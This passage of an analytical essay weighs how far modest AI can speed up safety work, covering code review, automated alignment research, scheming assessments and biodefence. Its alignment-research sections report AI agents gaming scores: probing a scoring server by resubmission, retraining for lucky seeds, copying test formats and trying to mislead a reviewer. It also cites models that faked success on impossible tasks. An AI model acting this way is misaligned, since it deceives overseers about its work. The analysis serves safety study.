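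Long projects are also likely to include steps that build or modify other AI systems. *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to make its successors quantilizers. Once a different kind of system takes over some of the work, the limit no longer covers the remaining steps.

### Human choice as further optimization

People who ask an AI for several answers and keep their favourite add selection that q does not include, as the defenders did when they chose among a million plans. If they pick a favourite out of ten at each step of the 20-step project, the limit on harms that add up rises from one in 5,000 to one in 500. The limit for a combination rises from 10²⁰ times its original probability to 10⁴⁰ times (about 133 bits).

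The people choosing may see dangers that the score leaves out, so their choices could make the project safer. But if they choose whatever looks most impressive, they are optimizing even harder for much the same thing as the AI.

Lowering q has a similar effect. *Embedded Agency* describes the quantilizer's setting as a knob that seems to improve performance while increasing risk, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. The many-step arithmetic suggests how this could happen. Halving q from 0.1 to 0.05 only doubles the limit on harms that add up, but over 20 steps it multiplies the limit on harms that depend on a combination of steps by 2²⁰, about a million. A team watching for an increase in small accidents might see nothing alarming before a dangerous combination becomes likely.

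Rejecting bad work involves much less selection than choosing the best work. If a reviewer rejects the worst tenth of outputs and accepts the first one that passes, the remaining outputs become at most 1/0.9 times likelier at each step, or about eight times likelier over 20 steps. Picking a favourite out of ten at every step raises that limit to 10²⁰. People who want to use human judgement without adding much optimization should therefore use it mainly as a veto. This stops working if they reject nearly everything, because a reviewer who accepts only one output in ten is as selective as a quantilizer with q = 0.1.

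### Checks between steps

The obvious remedy for dangerous combinations is to have a reviewer examine all the accumulated work after every five steps and stop the project if a dangerous combination is forming. Between two reviews, a particular sequence could then become at most 10⁵ times more likely, an increase of about 17 bits. A dangerous combination would have to be completed within five steps or get past the reviewer.

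The reviewer has to look at the whole project, because checking each new step separately would miss the combination in the software example. Reviews also have to keep up with the work. Software is the best place to check this, because AI has already increased the amount of software being written and companies keep detailed records.

Developers usually submit a change to shared code as a "pull request", which a colleague can review before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company that had set out to double output with AI. By April 2026, pull requests had risen to 3.1 times their early-2025 volume, but the number of reviewers had risen to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

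The company dealt with the extra volume mostly by having AI review pull requests. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Human reviewers also commented less often, on about 39 per cent of pull requests at first and 21 per cent by the end, while they approved about half without comment throughout.

Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They caution that the measure misses defects, incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain. It would also miss a dangerous combination until the last part was in place. AI reviewers may well catch many ordinary mistakes, but they can overlook the same problems as the AI that wrote the code.

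Other data are mixed on whether AI-assisted code gets less human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted pull requests per quarter. Humans other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of those written without detectable AI. The rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappears when the data are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for it.

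The rate was much lower, below 30 per cent in the full data, for contributors whom the study calls "fleet operators", a name that suggests people running many agents at once. Their work already got less review in early 2024, when the rate was about 50 per cent, so AI may not be the only reason. Human reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on every kind of pull request, with or without AI.

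*On Autopilot?* (2026) found even less review in open-source projects, where anyone can inspect the code and many people can contribute. Of the accepted pull requests that humans made with AI, 79 per cent received no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors who had written little of the existing code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

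Most mistakes in ordinary software are easy to fix, so some of this may be sensible. A laboratory doing safety research could, with good reason, insist on much more review. But these figures make it hard to assume that review will keep up without deliberate effort, especially when a project is under pressure to go faster.

### How much faster the whole project goes

The benefits of many small contributions also depend on the parts of a project that AI does not speed up. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

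1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If 80 per cent of a project runs ten times faster, the whole project runs about 3.6 times faster:

| Share of the work that runs ten times faster | Speed-up of the whole project | Speed-up if that share took no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

This matters for Christiano's argument that AI only has to speed up protective work as much as it speeds up dangerous work. Suppose both kinds of research use the same AI, which makes the automated parts ten times faster. Protective research needs human judgement for 20 per cent of its work, and dangerous research for only 5 per cent. If the protective work would take 20 years at human speed and the dangerous work 30, AI reduces these to 5.6 and about 4.4 years. The dangerous work now finishes first, even though both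 sides used the same AI. If the human shares were the other way round, AI would speed up the protective work more.

A project with many steps can also fail because one step goes wrong. If each of 20 steps succeeds 95 per cent of the time and all of them have to succeed, the project succeeds only 36 per cent of the time. Cheap AI has an advantage here because it can try again. If someone notices each failure and the AI gets one more independent attempt at that step, the project's success rate rises to 95 per cent. This only works for failures that somebody notices, so the benefit also depends on good checks.

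### Evidence from software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) ran the largest study of how far such gains get, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They combined public records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, with data on when those developers started using AI. They compared each one with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who seemed not to use AI at the time of the comparison week might have been using it privately. They also checked that the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, and ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI to see whether the method produced false effects.

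Developers who used all three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code as before and saved 180 per cent more changes to their code. However, they worked on only 50 per cent more projects and published only 30 per cent more releases, the finished versions that users can install. Most of the gain was therefore lost before the software was ready to publish. According to MIT Sloan's account of the study, developers say they can do in minutes what used to take a day. This is compatible with the smaller rise in releases if writing code was only one of several slow stages.

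Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with new human or AI work. The "elasticity of substitution" measures how easily more code can make up for a shortage of human effort later on, and they estimate it at 0.25. Unlimited code could produce unlimited output only if the elasticity were at least 1, so output in the model stays limited however good AI is at writing code.

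Suppose that 1 per cent more code initially raises the next stage's output by half a per cent, and that human effort stays the same. With their estimate of 0.25, doubling the code raises output by 21 per cent, and unlimited code raises it by only 26 per cent. After the first doubling, more code adds little until someone improves the next stage.

Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that holding human effort fixed is a simplification, because people can move to the stages where they are most needed. Their model also implies that the same improvement helps more at a later stage, because fewer bottlenecks follow it. AI that speeds up reviewing or testing could therefore help a project more than another improvement in writing code. So modest AI could contribute more than the 30 per cent figure alone suggests.

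They also looked at four large software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new applications rose overall, though the increase varied widely among them, but total use of new applications in the first three months after launch did not rise in any of the four. The extra applications may be poor, or users may need more time to find them, and the data don't show which. The study measures quality only indirectly and leaves out some important parts of the market, especially software made for businesses and software that companies write for their own use.

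The company that He and colleagues studied sells software to businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling accepted pull requests per engineer within a year. The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of AI, because other things also changed at the company. The researchers therefore compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that output rose by a factor of 1.46. It rose by about 12 per cent when developers adopted the tools and kept rising as they used them more. However, nobody assigned the tools at random, and two stricter methods gave smaller effects, one of which was not statistically significant.

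Developers do not seem to have produced the extra pull requests by splitting their work to reach the target, because the typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines and developers added new features and fixed bugs at more than twice the earlier rate. The gain was 44 per cent in newer code and a statistically uncertain 12 per cent in older code. He and colleagues treat their results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average, because the company had unlimited access to AI tools and many new projects.

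The two studies are compatible. Pull requests are an intermediate step in software production. In Demirer and colleagues' data, they rose to about 2.5 times their earlier level, while releases rose to 1.3 times theirs. A company can therefore double its pull requests without doubling what its customers receive. Many small contributions add up, but the total grows much more slowly than their number. Safety research may have more stages that depend on human judgement than software does, and its tools are probably less mature.

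As AI does more of the other work, cutting human review becomes more tempting. If the slow 20 per cent of the earlier project consists of review, halving it raises the speed-up from 3.6 to 5.6, but also removes half of the checking meant to catch dangerous combinations.

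## Alignment research: what AI has achieved and whether its work can be checked

Christiano's plan depends more on alignment research than on any other use of modest AI. Mistakes in that research could also do the most damage, because developers may rely on the results when they decide whether a new system is safe. In several experiments in 2026, researchers gave AI agents alignment problems, or similar ones, and let the agents work for days with little human help. The agents did very well when a computer could score the work and badly when success depended on judgement.

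### A weak model teaching a stronger one

People may someday have to train and judge AI systems much more capable than they are. Researchers study a small version of this problem by training a strong model on a weaker model's labels, some of which are wrong. The strong model may copy the mistakes, or it may use its greater knowledge to work out the correct labels.

The measure of success is called performance gap recovered, or PGR:

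PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's best score − teacher's score)

The student's best score is its score after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher answers 60 per cent of questions correctly and the student could reach 80 per cent with correct labels. If the student reaches 70 per cent with the teacher's flawed labels, the PGR is 0.5.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The student was a small open model, about eight times the size of its teacher, that had to judge which of two chatbot answers was better. Each copy of Claude proposed methods, ran experiments and sent its predictions to a server, which returned a PGR. The copies shared their findings and code.

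Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The nine copies reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. If the two people each worked eight hours a day, the AI had about seven times as many hours as they did. This makes the comparison uneven, but modest AI is supposed to contribute by doing a large amount of cheap work.

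Running more copies helped much more when the copies tried different things. The researchers gave each copy a vague starting direction, such as looking inside the model or changing the weight of different examples. Without these hints, the copies soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still nearly tripled the human score. The copies also did worse when the researchers told them exactly which steps to follow.

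The methods also worked to some extent on other tasks. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The code score was about twice the human baseline. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at code.

The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems Anthropic uses to train its products. This method estimates how likely the weak teacher is to be wrong about each example, combines that estimate with the strong model's own answer, and trains the student on the corrected labels. It improved the score by half a point, which could easily have been chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the most effective method, but its PGR in the original experiment was only 0.78 according to the full study, so the best method may never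 have been tested in production. Wen and colleagues suspect that the way they elicited the model's answers was too crude. They also note that the AI's ideas tended to exploit peculiarities of the models and data it worked with.

#### How the AI gamed the score

Some copies of Claude raised the PGR without solving the problem. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and chose that answer. On the coding task, the student was supposed to judge whether a program was correct, but some copies ran the programs and looked at the results. Others worked out which programs came from the same AI model and which models tended to write correct ones.

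The copies also exploited the scoring server. A copy could change one answer, resubmit everything and see whether the score went up, which revealed the correct answer to that question. Copies also trained the same model many times with different random starting points and kept the result that happened to score highest.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. They fixed the weaknesses they found, but the AI found others. Limiting submissions worked only when the limit was extremely strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

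Anthropic says the researchers detected and disqualified the cheating entries. But even copies that did not cheat could submit as often as they liked, and so fit their methods to the test questions. The 0.97 therefore probably overstates how good the best method was, and its results on mathematics and code are better evidence. Testing on less familiar questions does not always expose a trick either. On mathematics and code, methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on test questions that were harder or came from a different source.

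### Repairing ten known faults

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a broader study with stronger protection against cheating. They asked AI systems acting as researchers to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, power-seeking, helping with disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs).

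Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each copy would read the existing research, propose a training method and try it for about half an hour on one GPU. Before each trial, it had to write a short paper explaining the method, and another copy of Opus 4.8 compared the paper with the code.

The score combined three to five tests of the same fault. For each test, the researchers measured what fraction of the gap to a perfect result the method closed, then took the geometric mean of those fractions. A method that made no progress on one test would score zero overall, so it had to improve on all of them. The AI never saw the test questions. The researchers also kept one more test secret for each fault and rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

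For all ten faults, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the secret test. The improvements also appeared in larger models, up to 4.7 times the size of the originals. There was also improvement in almost every case on Petri, a tool in which one AI invents situations to provoke bad behaviour and an AI judge scores the response. The variety of tests mattered, because methods that the AI had optimized for a single test did not generalize.

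The repairs were partial. In two separate runs on sycophancy, the full set-up closed 23 and 29 per cent of the gap to a perfect score. The repairs may also have had a side effect. After the best method for each of the ten faults was applied, the models were worse at following precise instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points out of 100 for five of the faults. These methods still passed the researchers' check because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The researchers say the check rules out a collapse in ability but not a smaller loss.

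#### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had written about the fault in question. Each person had up to eight hours, and together they covered seven of the ten faults. The AI's best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours. Running one AI researcher cost about $4 an hour, while each person received $150 an hour.

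But the people submitted their ideas without seeing how well they worked, while the AI could test its ideas and improve them. The AI's winning method was also the best of about 150 attempts, so its score partly reflects luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. They think people should choose the tests, AI should search for promising methods, and people should then refine them.

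Another experiment better tests whether the AI needed human ideas. The researchers started 30 runs from the human proposals and let the AI choose its own direction in 30 others. Both groups did about equally well. The AI seems able to find a reasonable starting point by itself for faults that people already know how to measure.

The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent, which is less than the earlier study would suggest. Mostly the AI retrained the same model to try for a lucky score. In ten cases it made training data that copied the format of a test, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer, once planning to "defend it as a generic pressure pattern". None of the methods that the researchers reported as their best came from these attempts. The count includes only cheating that the monitors caught, and Chen and colleagues warn that a more determined AI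 could be harder to catch.

#### Helping to align a stronger model

The final experiment is closer to what a safety plan would require. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. In about 60 hours, it tested more than 50 sets of training data and raised the model's alignment score to 65 per cent. After Anthropic's full alignment training, the released Opus 4.8 scored 72 per cent.

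This is a small example of the chain described earlier, in which each AI helps align a somewhat more capable one. The result is encouraging, especially since the best solution used only about 2,400 examples. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the same kind of audit that produced the final score. The researchers also didn't test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks. The experiment shows that a weaker model can do much of the work of improving a known score, but it doesn't show that the resulting model would be safe with real power.

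### When nobody can score the answer in advance

Research often begins with a question for which nobody has a good test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. For each paper, the agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and separate credit for GPUs. Someone who had worked on the original paper then graded the result.

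One question, which is close to alignment research, was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about detecting when new data fall outside what a model can handle. The reviewers gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents used Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that did so well in Chen and colleagues' study. It had different tools in the two studies, but the results probably differed mainly because of the task. When the model had a score to improve, it could try many methods and keep the best, but on an open question it had to decide what would count as a good answer.

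The agents had little trouble with the practical work. They read the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired GPU servers that kept crashing. The reviewers thought the agents' initial ideas resembled their own. But the agents tested those ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets, and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. One agent tried several ways of detecting a change in the data, and when they failed, it concluded that no such method could work. Its reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

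AI reviewers noticed many of the same faults as the human experts, and the agents' own reviewer rejected every draft. The agents responded by adding qualifications and making smaller claims. They did not start again, although both had more than half of their budget for running the model left at the end.

This was mostly a failure of judgement, not honesty. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or invented results to make their papers look better. Helper agents misreported results five times, but the main agent caught each mistake. The agents also dropped attractive claims when their experiments didn't support them.

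The study is small, with two questions and five runs, two of which were trials. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI self-improvement will soon get out of control, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced their interpretation. A run with another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had nearly all the same problems. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model at the time because Anthropic had limited the model's abilities in AI research.

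More recent models may do better, but the result is a good reason not to assume that an AI able to repair ten known faults can also run a research programme on faults nobody knows how to measure.

### The speed-up of capabilities research

The same AI systems also help companies build more capable AI. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "led" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90 per cent of the work, Claude did at least large parts under close human direction. It was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

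These figures come from Anthropic's own records and depend on its model's judgement. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that the company collected about 15,000 tasks from July and had Claude assess how much of each kind of work AI was doing. This may be a reasonable way to track a trend, but the exact percentage is uncertain.

It is also weak evidence about speed. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic reported in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not believe AI had doubled the speed. The bottleneck formula from the previous section makes this less surprising. If 26 per cent of the work took no time at all and the rest took as long as before, the research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes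 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the constraint at the company.

Anthropic reports that in one week in July, safety work received about 6 per cent of the computing power the company used for AI research and development, and about 12 per cent of the computing power used for the part of that research driven by AI. The company cautions that safety research can take a lot of effort without needing as much computing power as training a frontier model. None of these figures measures how much faster alignment research is going, so they cannot show whether it is keeping pace.

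Figures for Anthropic's main internal platform give an idea of how much supervision people can provide. About 30,000 agents were working on it at any given time in August. Automatic monitors flagged about 100,000 records a week, and people received about 50 of the most urgent ones, or one in 2,000. These monitors look for dangerous actions, such as an agent trying to delete a file. Finding a subtle mistake in research usually takes much longer than noticing such an action.

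### How honest AI could produce false confidence

Much of the worry about automated alignment research is that scheming AIs might sabotage it. In May 2026, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, argued in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that such research could fail even if no AI was scheming. They think it could produce a convincing but wrong assessment that the next system is safe, leading its developers to release a dangerous one.

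Their argument starts with the developers' need to know how likely the next system is to scheme. Developers cannot measure this directly, because it would be reckless to give a powerful system a real chance to take over and see what it does. So they have to rely on proxies, such as tests of honesty, signals from inside the model, and experiments on weaker models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned.

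Someone then has to judge what those proxies imply about a more powerful system in a situation it has never encountered. Bowkis and colleagues call this a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task", one with no clear standard for success and on which human judgement is systematically unreliable. Deciding whether a photograph contains a bus is different, because people can easily recognize the answer even though they cannot write down the rule.

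If people train an AI on their own flawed judgements, it will learn some of the same mistakes, and people who share those misconceptions will then approve its work. Other sciences have had similar problems and recovered. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the ether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. But alignment researchers may not get the chance to learn from a badly mistaken safety assessment, because the developers might release the system before anyone finds the error.

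#### Why AI's mistakes may be harder to catch

Human research contains errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect the errors in AI research to be harder to find. Training rewards an AI for work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain are the ones people miss. AI may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for. For example, an agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model taking it.

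The amount of work to check is another problem, as it is in software, because hurried reviewers miss more. AI may also eventually produce arguments that no human can follow. Anthropic calls a similar possibility "alien science", though its researchers could still understand the methods in their own study.

Current systems provide some evidence for this concern. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29 per cent of the time. They accept that many such errors are still easy to catch. The tests show that AI sometimes fakes success instead of admitting failure, but not how often it would do so in a careful research programme.

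#### Five studies with the same flaw

An assessment can be badly wrong even if the reasoning in every study behind it is sound. Copies of one AI have the same training, so they may use the same methods and assumptions, and one false assumption can make many of their studies wrong.

A small invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that a new AI is as likely as not to be a schemer, and that five studies look for scheming and find none. Each study always clears an honest AI, but also wrongly clears a schemer 20 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that all five would clear a schemer is

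0.2⁵ = 0.00032

The chance that this AI is a schemer is then 0.00032/1.00032, or about 0.03 per cent.

Now suppose that all five studies assume that a schemer's written reasoning will reveal its plans, and that there is a 10 per cent chance that this is false. If it is false, all five studies clear every schemer. If it is true, each study independently misses a schemer about 11 per cent of the time. Any one study still misses 20 per cent of schemers overall, exactly as before. But the probability that all five miss one is now

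0.1 + 0.9 × 0.11⁵ ≈ 0.1

The chance that the AI is a schemer is therefore 0.1/1.1, or about 9 per cent, which is nearly 300 times the earlier estimate. More studies of the same kind barely help:

| Number of studies that find no scheming | Chance of a schemer if mistakes are independent | Chance of a schemer if the studies share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | 4% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 9% |
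| 100 | Practically zero | 9% |

A reviewer who examined each study separately would see no difference between the two cases. One more study that did not depend on the assumption, and also missed 20 per cent of schemers, would reduce the 9 per cent to about 2 per cent. That study would be worth more than any number of further studies that depended on the assumption.

Something like this could easily happen in practice. Wen and colleagues' agents soon settled on similar ideas when they had no separate starting directions. In Chen and colleagues' study, 98 per cent of the methods for reducing sycophancy used the same basic approach, which came from one earlier paper. Such similarity does no harm when an independent test decides which method works, but it is a serious problem when the evidence is the number of studies that agree.

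One reader of the Institute's argument doubted that people would be so easily misled. If people know that AI research often contains hidden mistakes, they will give it less weight, and a million AI papers might change their minds only as much as a few thousand human ones. This response is sensible and would prevent some false confidence, but much of the promised speed-up would disappear because people couldn't rely on the research.

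### Whether checking is easier than producing

In his 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano rejected the claim that people could not verify an AI's contributions to alignment research. He argued that in almost every field of research and development, checking work is much easier than producing it. A mathematician, for example, can follow a proof that took someone else years to find. If the same is true of alignment, people can benefit from an AI's research without trusting the AI very much.

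The 2026 experiments give him some support. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and checking the AI's methods than they would have spent inventing them. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, AI reviewers recognized faults that the agents writing the papers could not repair. AI is also becoming good at one laborious part of checking, rerunning a published study's code to see whether it gives the same results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems could do this for about 20 per cent of the papers in a standard test in 2024, and fifteen months later they had almost no room left to improve on it.

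But a reviewer who rejects bad work is useful only if they would also accept good work. Both papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study were bad, so nobody knows whether the AI reviewers recognized this or would have rejected any paper. Rerunning an experiment's code also does not show that the experiment was good.

Human experts are not very consistent judges. Kirgis and colleagues describe two occasions when NeurIPS had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated. These were ordinary papers by human researchers, in a field where people can usually run more experiments. Deciding whether a body of evidence shows that a powerful AI is safe is probably harder.

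Even where checking is easier, people may not be able to do enough of it. Suppose checking a study takes a tenth as long as producing it. Twenty people can then check the work of 200 researchers. If AI does the work of 2,000, they can check only a tenth of it. Other AIs could check the rest, but in Chen and colleagues' study, copies of the model that wrote the code reviewed it, and they might miss the same errors.

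Christiano's claim therefore seems right for much of alignment research, particularly where an experiment or proof can reveal a mistake. It is much less secure for the final judgement that a system is safe, which depends on the kind of work people find hardest to check and where a mistake could be fatal.

### Using research that people can check to improve the rest

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith treats this difference between kinds of research as central. He is most optimistic about work that people can check with experiments or formal methods such as mathematical proof. He is more worried about conceptual research, which relies mainly on thinking and argument. This includes identifying new dangers, choosing an overall strategy and deciding whether the available evidence shows that a system is safe.

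He also separates ordinary experimental science from work that only has to improve a number. A biologist has to decide which experiment is worth doing and what its result means, even though later experiments can correct her. The distinction helps to explain the results from 2026:

| Kind of research | How people can check it | Results of the three experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Improving a measured score | Measure it again on new tests | AI beat the human baselines in both Anthropic studies, with some cheating |
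| Open experimental questions | Judge the evidence and do further experiments | Experts rejected both AI papers |
| Mathematics and formal proof | Follow the proof or check it by computer | None |
| Conceptual research | Think and argue | None |

The strongest results thus come from the research that is easiest to check. Carlsmith notes that capabilities research famously has many scores to improve, so AI with these strengths may speed up capabilities research more than alignment research. But he thinks alignment research has an advantage over biology or physics, because researchers can look inside an AI model and repeat experiments at computer speed. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to make AI better at ordinary science, which could help alignment research.

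His plan is to automate experimental alignment research first and use it to find better ways to check conceptual work. For example, researchers could put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find people who cannot spot them, and test whether a debate between two AIs helps them do so. They could also hide recent results in a difficult field from an AI and see whether people who don't know the field can use the AI to reach them.

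Researchers could also study how an AI's reliability changes as problems get harder. Suppose people can check answers to problems at levels 1 and 2, but not at level 3. They could train an AI on level 1 and see how well it does on level 2. If it does well, they have some reason to trust it on level 3. AIs that do research could run thousands of such experiments and look for patterns that people would miss.

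Bowkis and colleagues also recommend research of this kind, but they stress how hard it is to know that the last step works. Doing well on questions with known answers may not carry over to questions that nobody can yet answer. Similarly, when people break a hard judgement into small parts, they may judge every part correctly and still combine them badly, as in the example of the five studies. Bowkis and colleagues suggest, among other things, having AI condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people can examine properly.

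Carlsmith accepts that these methods may not go far enough, and that a scheming AI could behave well on the easier problems to gain trust on the harder ones. He is cautiously optimistic that building a trustworthy AI researcher will not itself require great conceptual advances. If so, people could do most of the necessary conceptual work themselves, including making the final decision about whether to trust the AI. But the plan also needs AI that can do experimental research as well as the best human experts, and the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study were still well short of that.

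## Biodefence: what modest AI can speed up and what it cannot

Biodefence protects people from dangerous disease outbreaks, whether they come from nature, a laboratory accident or a deliberate attack. Carlsmith includes it among the ways AI could improve safety, because an AI trying to disempower humanity might use biological weapons. Biodefence results are also easier to check than a judgement that a powerful AI is safe. For example, researchers can mix an antibody with a virus and see whether the virus still infects cells.

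Biodefence is a chain of tasks. Somebody has to notice an outbreak, and people have to slow its spread while researchers design a vaccine or treatment, test it, manufacture it and get it to those at risk. Modest AI can help with all of them, but it speeds up some much more than others.

### Noticing an outbreak and slowing it down

The first signs of an outbreak may be scattered among clinic notes, laboratory results and genetic sequences. A good epidemiologist can recognize an unusual cluster in such records, and modest AI could look for one in every district every day, but only where records exist. In 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo had the largest recorded outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, one of four viruses that cause Ebola disease in people. According to an Ars Technica article that SoylentNews reposted in June, late detection let the virus spread out of control in an area with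 armed conflict and a very mobile population. Additional clinics and test kits would probably have helped more than better analysis.

Analysis becomes more useful once the data exist. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), a partnership of governments and philanthropies that funds vaccine development, is paying $3.9 million for three projects on the outbreak. The projects combine disease reports with genetic data and records of people's movements to forecast where the virus will spread next, according to CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026).

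People can prepare to slow the spread of a germ without knowing which germ it will be. Good masks, air filters and far-ultraviolet light (a short wavelength that inactivates airborne germs and seems to do little harm to skin and eyes) should work against many airborne viruses, including new ones. They would do much less against Ebola, which spreads mainly through contact with body fluids. AI could simulate airflow in thousands of kinds of building, compare filter designs and review the safety studies on far-ultraviolet light, but people would still have to make and install the equipment. ARPA-H, a US health research agency, has committed up to $156 million to improving indoor air, according to Fierce Biotech's *ARPA-H director eyes future beyond vaccines, 'winning the biotech race' against China*.

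Small improvements can add up especially well here. Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease by its reproduction number R, the average number of people that each infected person infects. If three measures independently prevent fractions a, b and c of infections, R falls to

R × (1 − a) × (1 − b) × (1 − c)

Suppose each infected person infects three others on average (R = 3), and each of three measures prevents a third of the infections that would otherwise occur. One measure lowers R to 2 and two lower it to 1.33, so the outbreak keeps growing. All three lower it to 0.89, and the outbreak dies out. These figures are invented, and real measures may protect some people twice and leave others exposed. But several ordinary improvements can together stop an outbreak even though none of them is a pivotal act.

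### Designing antibodies and vaccines

AI's best laboratory results so far are in design. Kyle Swanson and colleagues asked a team of AI agents called the Virtual Lab to find new ways to block recent variants of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19 (*Nature*, July 2025). One agent led the project and chose specialists, such as an immunologist, while another looked for faults in their work. According to Stanford's *Researchers create ‘virtual scientists’ to solve complex biological problems* (2025), the agents took only a few days, and people intervened about 1 per cent of the time.

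The agents chose to work on nanobodies, which are small, simple antibody fragments. *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The agents started from four known nanobodies and looked for changes that would help the nanobodies bind to the new variants. One program estimated whether a change was biologically plausible, another predicted how the altered nanobody would fit the virus, and a third estimated how strongly it would bind. The agents combined the results into a single score and selected 92 candidates.

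When a laboratory made the candidates, more than 90 per cent came out as soluble proteins, and two had gained the ability to bind to recent variants. Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food* quotes John Pak, whose laboratory did the tests, as calling the agents' approach quite creative but also "very reasonable". That description fits modest AI well, because a skilled human team might have chosen the same approach, and Kim and colleagues note that earlier teams had improved existing nanobodies in a similar way. They also note that binding is only a start, because researchers still had to find out whether the nanobodies prevent infection, how long they last in the body and whether they are safe.

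*Multimodal reasoning for broadly neutralizing antibody discovery* (Lou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes ImmuneAgent, a more recent system that has got further. It uses AI agents to look for rare antibodies that block many variants of a virus. It searches the antibodies that vaccinated or infected people already produce, rather than designing them from scratch, then suggests which ones to test and learns from the results. Of the 110 candidates the researchers made, 60 neutralized a virus and 12 did so broadly. Five gave mice complete protection against a lethal dose of influenza, comparable to an antibody already in clinical development. The paper is a preprint, so other scientists may not yet have reviewed it.

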